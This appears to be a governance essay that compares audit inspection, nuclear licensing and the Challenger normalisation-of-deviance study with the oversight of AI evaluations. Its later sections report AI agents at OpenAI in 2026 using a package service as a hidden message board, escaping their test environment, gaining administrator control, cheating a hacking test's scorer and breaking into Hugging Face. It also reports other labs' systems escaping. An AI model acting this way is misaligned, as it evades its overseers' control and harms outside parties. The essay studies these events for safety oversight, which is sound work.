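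Several proposals would bring parts of this system to AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Siegel-Singh also favours pooled funding, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Kalkar and colleagues would have the fund's administrator assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they concluded. Evaluators who had no part in the original work would review disputed findings. Pooled funding alone would not be enough if developers could still choose their evaluators or refuse them access.

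Repeating an AI test would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but a model may give different answers to the same question, and the developer may have updated it since the first test. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree. To check the first team's work fairly, the second team would need the same version of the model, the original instructions and the full logs. California's requirement to keep audit records for ten years may help, provided that auditors record enough detail.

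### Inspecting the work of financial auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose and pay their own auditors, but a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. Listed companies and brokers fund the inspections through a levy, so the inspectors don't depend on the audit firms for their income.

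In about 46% of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, because the PCAOB picks many audits that look risky. But the accountants who led these audits were licensed, had passed demanding exams, were bound by a code of conduct and had to continue their education. A certification for AI evaluators would therefore be unlikely to remove the need for inspection.

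Better evidence on whether inspections improve audits comes from auditors outside the United States. Many foreign companies list their shares there, and their auditors have to register with the PCAOB. For years some countries let its inspectors in while others refused. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors from the two groups of countries in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the next year, and they more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups of auditors hadn't differed in this way before inspections began.

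All the auditors in this comparison were registered, but only some could have their work inspected. This suggests that California's register will have less effect than its supporters hope unless someone also inspects the audits. However, countries that admit foreign inspectors may have been improving their own supervision at the same time. Auditors who fear inspection may also issue more warnings than their clients deserve, which would look like better auditing in these figures.

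In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm responded by issuing more unfavourable opinions on clients' controls. It gave more of these opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors, so the auditors weren't just being harsher with everyone.

Audit firms have also tried to cheat the inspectors. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff went back over the files to improve them. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. AI evaluators could do the same if they knew in advance which of their tests an inspector would repeat.

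The Commission also found that KPMG auditors had shared the answers to internal training exams, and that some had altered the software to lower the pass mark. Three years later EY paid $100 million after some of its auditors cheated on the ethics exams that accountants need for their licences. People seldom share answers with colleagues unless they expect them to accept the answers and keep quiet. Cheating therefore seems to have become a norm in parts of both firms, even though the profession depends on honesty, and the exams had not prevented it.

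An inspectorate for AI evaluations would need staff who could recognise a badly run test, and most people with that skill already work for developers or evaluators. It could start by choosing a few evaluations at random each year, reading the logs and asking evaluators why they let particular tests continue. Visiting only every year or so would still miss most of what happens overnight. Nuclear regulators avoid relying on infrequent visits by stationing resident inspectors at plants.

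## Nuclear power: licensed operators, accredited training and inspected plants

American nuclear plants combine nearly all the measures described so far. Operators hold individual licences and practise in simulators, an industry body accredits their training, and federal inspectors have offices at the plants. Most of this system took shape after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Serious accidents have been rare since then, but in 2002 workers at a plant with licensed operators and accredited training found a deep cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel.

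### Operators who had passed the exam

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Their instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply that would have kept the fuel covered. About half of the core melted.

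President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the operators' training may have been adequate for normal running but had paid too little attention to serious accidents. The simulator they trained on was not programmed to reproduce the conditions they faced during the accident. Yet all the operators held licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Candidates could fail the emergency procedures part of the licensing exam and still pass if their average was high enough.

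A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel, but the company didn't pass this on to its customers before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the instructors there couldn't have included it in their training.

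*Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's audit office (GAO) of eight investigations, reports that most investigators blamed the accident on a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but hadn't considered most of them important.

The Kemeny Commission wanted operators to train at accredited institutions, practise regularly on better simulators and keep retraining throughout their careers. It also wanted the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check whether plants met them.

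### Licences that operators have to keep earning

The NRC licenses reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct them. Candidates take a written exam, show an examiner how they would carry out particular tasks, and handle simulated emergencies as part of a crew. The pass mark for the written exam is 80%. Senior candidates answer 25 extra questions about their own duties and must score at least 70% on those as well as 80% overall.

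Since the late 1980s, plants have generally used simulators that copy their own control rooms, down to the alarms and switches. An examiner can simulate a valve that sticks open while its indicator light shows it as closed, and watch how long the crew takes to notice. As in aviation, crew members learn how their colleagues react as well as what the procedure requires.

A licence lasts six years, during which operators take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. Anyone who fails comes off licensed duties until they have retrained and passed. Operators who spend too little time on shift must work under supervision before they can take the controls again.

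### How the industry accredits its courses

Nuclear plants design their courses through what they call the systematic approach to training. For technicians who repair valves, the approach has five steps:

1. Analyse the job to establish which tasks it involves and what each requires.
2. Turn the analysis into objectives, such as reassembling a valve so that it doesn't leak.
3. Design and teach the course to meet those objectives.
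4. Test whether each trainee has met them.
5. Check how trained technicians perform at work and revise the course accordingly.

The last step is the most unusual. If technicians pass the course but the valves they repair keep leaking, the plant must find out whether the course is at fault. How well technicians apply their training on the job therefore affects what the course teaches.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979, runs the accreditation programme. An accrediting board reviews each plant's courses every few years and can put them on probation or withdraw accreditation. The board's members include utility executives, educators, training experts from other industries and people nominated by the NRC.

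At first the NRC endorsed this arrangement in a policy statement instead of writing rules. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had told the NRC to set binding requirements. A 1993 rule requires plants to use the systematic approach for nine groups of staff, including maintenance technicians and engineers. INPO still accredits the courses, but plants must by law train their staff properly whether or not INPO is satisfied.

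Nobody has tested the effect of accreditation on its own. Every operating American plant came under the programme within a few years, so researchers have no unaccredited plants for comparison.

### Why utilities listened to INPO

INPO also inspects each plant roughly every two years, sending a team that includes staff from other utilities for about two weeks. The team watches crews in the simulator, follows maintenance jobs and questions managers. INPO then rates the plant and discusses the rating with the utility's chief executive. A visiting supervisor who sees how another crew handles an alarm can bring the practice back to their own plant, much as intensive care units in Michigan learned from one another.

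*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains how INPO's standards came to matter even though it can't fine a utility or shut a reactor. The Three Mile Island accident had threatened the whole industry's existence, and executives believed that another serious accident could close plants whose owners had done nothing wrong. Each utility was therefore a hostage to the worst-run plant in the country. Rees calls the system that followed "communitarian regulation", in which an industry's members hold one another to shared standards.

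Chief executives applied much of the pressure. At private meetings, INPO told them how their plants rated against others, and a poor rating embarrassed them in front of people whose opinion they couldn't easily dismiss. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that licensed operators had been sleeping on duty. Supervisors had tolerated it, so it had become normal in that control room despite the licences. INPO sharply criticised the utility's corporate management as well as its operators, and the chief executive and president soon left.

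Insurance gave utilities a direct financial reason to cooperate. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner has to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor. Utilities also insure their property through NEIL, a company they jointly own, which has required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. NEIL (2025) aims to hold enough money for two losses at the policy limit, so a few bad accidents would be costly for all its members.

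INPO's ability to persuade also depended on government, because a chief executive who ignored its advice knew that the NRC could close the plant. A commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill asked whether oil companies could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

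Performance improved, with a typical American reactor going from several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But over the same period the NRC tightened its rules, and plants replaced equipment and gained experience. NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits improvements over a later 20-year period to the utilities' own culture, the NRC, INPO and a greater focus on the most important risks. Rees's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the history of one industry and can't show how much each part contributed.

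### Secrecy and industry control

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, arguing that staff are more candid with visitors who don't publish what they hear. Critics reply that people who live near a plant can't find out what its own industry thinks of it. Public Citizen sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them.

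The utilities also fund INPO, and their executives sit on its board. They have good reason to be strict with a dangerous plant that could ruin them all, but less reason to be strict about a bad habit they all share or to adopt an expensive precaution that no outsider demands.

Government oversight can weaken too. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress in the 1990s resisted the stricter enforcement introduced after 1979. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complains in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that the NRC's 2011 policy statement praised a positive safety culture without requiring plant owners to have one.

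### Inspectors on site

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after Three Mile Island. Most plants now have at least two. They can go almost anywhere without an escort, read the logs, attend planning meetings and visit the control room at night. The NRC normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff they inspect. Evaluators embedded in AI companies are in a similar position, but they depend on the company for access.

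Inspectors' findings affect how closely the NRC watches a plant. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes five levels of oversight, from routine inspection to unacceptable performance. The NRC's response can include extra inspections, meetings with management and an order to shut down. Inspectors also note when a finding seems to come from a wider problem. For example, if a technician did a job without an approved work order, the inspector may record both the missing order and a weakness in how the plant controls its work.

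Workers can take concerns directly to the NRC, which calls them allegations. A sudden increase in allegations may mean that a plant has become more dangerous, or that staff no longer trust managers to deal with problems.

### Surveys at 63 plants

Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and INPO, tested whether plants with better safety culture scores also performed better. In the summer of 2010, INPO surveyed about 100 randomly chosen people at nearly every American nuclear site. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, giving the researchers 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites. The final questionnaire had 60 items, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7, covering nine topics, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training.

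The researchers compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems.

| Survey score and performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score and unplanned shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Overall score and allegations to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Overall score and human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
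| Overall score and workers' accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Training quality and unplanned shutdowns | −0.46 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Questioning attitude and allegations to the NRC | −0.41 | −0.48 |

Based on the squared correlations, the overall score shared about 14% of its variation with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 and about 7% in 2011. If none of the measures were related, about 11 of the 220 correlations in the full results would still pass the usual significance test by chance. Far more than 11 passed, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it may explain some individual results.

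The result for training is the most relevant to credentials, but it is also one of the least stable. Sites whose staff thought well of their training had markedly fewer unplanned shutdowns in the same year, but this link had almost vanished a year later. Some of the 2010 shutdowns happened before the survey, so they might well have lowered crews' opinions of their training. The survey also can't show what accreditation achieves, because it measured staff opinion of training at plants that all took part in accreditation.

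Questioning attitude was more consistently linked to allegations. These items asked whether people at the plant promptly identify and report hazards. Where staff thought their colleagues did so, fewer people took concerns to the NRC in both years. One explanation is that people who expect a good response inside the plant don't need to go outside it.

The items about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns," were the least useful. Answers averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with performance. Nearly everyone claims to be responsible, so questions about colleagues are more likely to reveal a norm.

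Even those questions showed only modest differences between plants. The published figures for the overall score imply an ICC(1) of about 0.06. Averaging the answers of 46 people per site still gave reasonably stable overall scores, but an AI safety team is unlikely to have that many members.

Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that a single survey can't establish that culture caused the differences in performance. A well-funded plant, for example, could have both happier staff and newer pumps. They recommend repeating the survey over several years, but INPO owns the data, so outsiders can't easily do this.

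### Davis-Besse

The water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel. Control rods enter the vessel through metal tubes in its lid, called nozzles. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak onto the lid. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of the lid's steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which it wasn't designed to do. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have rapidly lost cooling water.

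Staff had seen warning signs for years. They found boric acid on the lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000 but didn't remove all of it. Photographs from 2000 showed reddish deposits running out of openings around the lid. Pure boric acid is white, so the colour suggested rust. From 1999, rust particles also clogged the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building, and staff eventually had to change them every day or two instead of once a month.

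Each sign had an innocent explanation. Joints above the lid had leaked before, and many engineers believed acid would dry on the hot surface and do little harm. The leak was also well below the limit at which operators had to shut down the reactor. Their licence exams prepared them for sudden failures that set off alarms, but this one developed over several years and mostly involved engineers and maintenance staff.

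In about 1990, engineers proposed cutting larger openings so that staff could inspect and clean the reactor lid properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, concluded in its own investigation that managers had put production first and done the minimum needed to satisfy regulators. Senior managers' bonuses had depended more on production than on safety, so an engineer who wanted to keep the reactor shut for another week to clean the lid would have been asking them to give up income.

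In 2001, after another plant discovered dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

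The NRC also relied on false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing information. Training in how acid damages steel could have corrected an honest mistake about the deposits, but it wouldn't have stopped people from misleading a regulator to keep the plant running.

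Resident inspectors were stationed at the plant and knew about some of the symptoms, including the clogged filters, but didn't connect them with the lid. An NRC task force found that the agency hadn't learned enough from earlier cases of acid corrosion and hadn't given its inspectors suitable guidance. INPO's visiting teams didn't find the cavity either.

The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced the lid and many senior managers, and the NRC required annual outside assessments of the plant, including its safety culture, for five years. The agency also ordered more thorough inspections of vessel lids at similar plants, and in 2006 it made safety culture a larger part of its oversight. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), drawn up with an industry advisory group, set out what utilities should expect of their leaders and staff. These changes addressed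 more than employees' knowledge. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) later argued likewise that anyone trying to change a safety culture should concentrate on how managers behave and make decisions.

### Could AI companies copy the system?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of AI models, information security and governance. Government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a developer's work if the risks were unacceptable. A governance audit could include a safety culture assessment like those at nuclear plants, but AI developers differ from utilities in ways that would affect how well such an assessment worked.

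| | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of tasks | Plants use much the same equipment for decades | New models can arrive every few months |
| Known failure modes | A long list from physics and operating history | A partial list that changes with each model |
| Simulators | Copies of each plant's control room | Sealed test environments, where a model may behave differently from how it behaves in use |
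| Inspection | Resident federal inspectors and regular INPO visits | Mostly evaluators whom the developer agrees to admit |
| Shared liability | Owners contribute to the cost of one another's accidents | Shared damage to reputation, but no comparable fund |
| Incident data | Decades of compulsory reports | Some new reporting duties and no long shared record |

A staff survey would be the easiest part to copy. An auditor could adapt the British nuclear questionnaire or INPO's within weeks, and the answers would help her decide whom to interview. But she couldn't easily check whether the scores predicted anything. A correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant across 63 sites, but across six AI companies it would have to exceed 0.81, far stronger than any link between a survey score and performance that Morrow and colleagues found. Until researchers can follow many teams over several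 years, a good score should count for little in a decision to release a model.

Accredited training would work better for stable duties, such as halting a test and preserving the logs, than for recognising that a new model is hiding an ability. As with team drills, developers would have to update the technical content for each major model. They could still apply the fifth step of the systematic approach by comparing what evaluators learned with what those evaluators did in later tests.

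Peer visits would be harder to arrange among AI developers. When INPO began, most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a visitor from another utility posed little commercial threat. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a rival's engineer could learn a great deal from two weeks on site. Developers might limit visits to reviewing how teams stop tests and handle reports, or send retired staff. They would find it harder to share the technical details that often explain why a test went wrong.

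Giving inspectors the power to enter and order a pause would remove developers' control over access, but inspectors would still need to know what to look for. At Davis-Besse, inspectors missed the effects of a type of corrosion that engineers had understood for years. AI inspectors can't rely on a comparable body of knowledge. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's test results, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI could cause harm. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. An inspector could confirm that staff followed the agreed procedure without knowing whether the procedure was good enough.

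AI developers already share the consequences of one another's failures to some extent, because the attacks by AI agents in 2026 led legislators to propose rules for the whole industry. Legislators could increase this shared risk by making developers split the cost of serious accidents. If five developers had to split a $10 billion loss equally, whoever caused it, each would have $2 billion at stake in how the other four behaved. That would give each a strong reason to demand good evaluators and honest reports from the others. But the developer that caused the accident would also pay only $2 billion, so it could have less incentive to be careful than if it had to pay the full $10 billion. Nuclear utilities limit this problem by making each plant use up its own insurance cover first and by linking insurance to INPO's ratings. An AI insurer could try the same approach, but it would need enough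 incident data to tell which practices deserve a lower premium.

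## Employer pressure and safety norms in AI companies

American nuclear workers who think their managers are ignoring a danger can report it to a federal inspector with an office at the plant. An evaluator at an AI company usually has to persuade a manager, who may have a release date to meet. In May and June 2026, staff at OpenAI saw AI agents getting around the restrictions on their test environments. The work continued, and in July agents attacked Hugging Face.

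Sociologists offer two explanations of how trained people come to tolerate departures from official procedure. One is decoupling, in which staff may know that their work departs from the procedure, and the other is the normalisation of deviance, in which they have stopped seeing it as a departure.

### Procedures that exist on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures help with the work. An organisation with the expected departments and certificates looks trustworthy, which brings it money and protects it from criticism. But following every procedure closely may slow the work down, and some procedures conflict with others. The organisation can then keep the procedures on paper and let staff work as they need to, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.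 Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and people trust their colleagues to do their jobs.

Suppose customers start asking a developer for certified evaluators, so the developer pays for a course and all its evaluators pass. The course teaches them to halt any test that leaves its permitted scope, but at this company only a manager can approve a halt. When a test leaves its scope overnight, the manager is asleep, so the evaluators let it finish and write up the breach in the morning. The evaluators know the rule and the customers are satisfied with the certificates, so nobody has much reason to change anything.

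One hazard that incentives create, according to Kroll and colleagues, is that staff carry out risk management for its own sake, whether or not it reduces risk. An assessor with enough access can detect this by comparing the company's handbook with its logs.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Normalisation of deviance is harder to detect because the official standard shifts along with the work. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the rings, but they found damage after several earlier flights. Vaughan traced a sequence that kept repeating:

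1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk was greater than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and returned safely.

Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, so the next damaged ring caused less alarm. On the night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), engineers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then those who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. They couldn't, and managers overruled them.

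On Vaughan's account, staff followed NASA's review procedures and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly. The disaster did not require anyone to be incompetent or to knowingly gamble with lives. Staff would have passed an exam on the procedures, so the exam would not have exposed the problem.

A certified evaluator who joins a team that has already accepted twenty small breaches of scope will probably find that her colleagues treat the next one as ordinary, much as staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant grew used to acid deposits. She may complete every risk form correctly, and an assessor would find that the logs matched the handbook. The assessor would have to go back several years to see how far the team's threshold had moved.

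### Applying the Challenger study to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are open to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure** makes safety checks look like obstacles.
- **False assurance** comes from treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps a warning in one department from reaching the people who could act on it.
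- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

The historical evidence comes from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The Boeing case illustrates the loss of oversight well, because the company's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the FAA, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Three Mile Island is a less clear example. Informal workarounds had become common there, but the operators had also never trained for the combination of faults they faced, which is closer to ignorance than to a gradual change in what they accepted.

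All three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how dangerous these mechanisms usually are. If 100 organisations worked under heavy deadline pressure and three had a disaster, a study of those three would find deadline pressure every time, even though the other 97 had the same pressure and no disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

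Much of their case about AI companies also rests on argument, with little observation from inside the companies. For example, they claim that AI staff who argue for caution must now overcome those who argue for speed, and they cite four works in support. Three of these date from 2018 or earlier, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The works may explain why a race would be dangerous, but they can't show how a company decided on a release in 2026.

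Testimony from former employees is more direct. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left OpenAI in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, had co-led a team working on the control of very capable AI, so he was well placed to know what resources it had. He complained that the team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and Barkett and colleagues concede that such departures are also consistent with an organisation learning under difficult conditions.

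One proposal is to use successive versions of companies' published safety policies to distinguish learning from normalising deviance. If a company is learning, its thresholds should change after new safety findings, whereas if it is normalising deviance, they should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Researchers could start on this now, although a published policy may change long after the practice it describes.

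Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies teach staff about normalisation of deviance. They also want safety teams to have the authority to delay a release and to report to someone other than the managers under pressure to ship. NASA's later history suggests that this authority and independence matter more than the training. Its staff knew about Challenger, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

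### Specialists without a veto

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers described companies in which policies, practices and outcomes had become disconnected from one another. They struggled to get attention for ethics because their companies organised work around product launches. They also found ethics hard to express in the metrics their companies used to set and reward goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to influence other teams.

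Specialists who depend on such relationships can advise against a launch but may not be able to stop it. If they try, they bear most of the risk, while their employer and the public share the benefit. Ali and colleagues found that people took a considerable personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised groups. If a specialist delays a launch, her coworkers can see the delay, but if she prevents some harm, nobody may ever know.

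These were ethics staff working on products, and evaluators who test frontier models may have more influence. But reorganisations affect frontier safety teams too. In August 2026 OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with severe risks, lost its leader. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected an earlier report that OpenAI had disbanded the team, after the company explained that its research leaders now reported to the head of safety. An evaluator who had persuaded the previous leader to support halting doubtful tests might have to persuade someone new.

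### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gave agents in its research environment access to Artifactory, a service for downloading software packages. In May 2026 the agents began using it to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and discovered that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about. Evaluations resumed on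 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The decision of 27 June bears directly on whether evaluators stop and report a test that leaves its scope. The alarm worked and staff investigated, but they let the run continue. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company's report for leaving out employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell why. A course with examples of agents leaving their scope might have changed the staff's advice if they thought a hacking test ought to produce network scanning, but probably not if they were worried about delaying the run.

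There is evidence of pressure to hurry at OpenAI, though not in that decision. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails sent months earlier, in which two employees told top executives they worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The newspaper saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a former employee's recollection. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

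OpenAI's own explanation of the incident focuses on security, configuration, supervision and the models themselves. Many agents shared login details, and Artifactory had previously unknown flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. It had also set them tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve a task honestly kept looking for ways to cheat.

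OpenAI says that in early July it did not yet understand what the message board implied, and that the leaders handling the breach were unaware of the board's significance. Training might have helped the team that noticed the board in May recognise it as a serious warning. But the team would still have needed to know whom to tell, and the leaders would have needed to listen.

The outside investigation couldn't settle whether OpenAI's priorities were to blame. One of its three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This explains what the agents did, but OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's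 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The sightings in May, the decision of 27 June and the executives' reply to the two employees all came before that period.

The table sets the four mechanisms from Barkett and colleagues against what is known about OpenAI.

| Mechanism | Historical example | Evidence from OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch had already slipped several times | Executives told employees that tests had to move quickly |
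| False assurance | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Tests resumed two days after a serious breach, but the reasoning isn't public |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled anomalies informally | Leaders handling the July breach were unaware of the significance of what another team had seen in May |
| Erosion of oversight | Boeing employees did certification work for the regulator | OpenAI chose the period that outsiders could investigate |

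The evidence is strongest for production pressure and structural secrecy. OpenAI never had an independent regulator comparable to Boeing's, so "erosion" describes the last mechanism poorly there.

Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their AI systems escaped test environments and attacked outside infrastructure, according to The New York Times. It is less clear than in OpenAI's case whether these companies failed to act on warnings.

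### What the companies changed

OpenAI's technical report sets out a plan of action under nine specific headings. None of them concerns the training or qualifications of staff.

| What the measure changes | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | 3 | Network and access protections, confined execution, automated security testing |
| Monitoring | 2 | More alerts, closer reading of models' written reasoning |
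| The models | 3 | Changes to both stages of model training, alignment audits |
| Authority and coordination | 1 | A centralised incident response process |
| Staff training or qualifications | 0 | None |

OpenAI also delayed some of its largest training runs. Staff training may well be part of the new incident response process, since people have to learn how it works. A company explaining a break-in to customers and legislators also has reason to emphasise technical measures. Still, the plan is consistent with the finding from workplace safety research that removing a hazard works better than teaching people to avoid it.

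The technical measures still depend on what staff do when an alarm goes off. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance when it replayed the Hugging Face incident. That may have been an easy test, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. Even a real 30-hour warning would be of little use if the on-call staff again advised letting the run continue. The new response process could help more than better alerts if it gives someone a clear duty to stop the run.

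In October, after pledging to admit outside evaluators, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices, hardware and internal systems. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for some categories, such as the internal designs of its models. The arrangement changes supervision and makes it clearer to staff what they may say, but it doesn't require evaluators at Anthropic or METR to hold any qualification.

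### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also helped to investigate it. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

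The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Balesni and Korbak had been arguing inside the company against designs that would stop staff from reading a model's written reasoning. Security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

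OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, they did so more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns.

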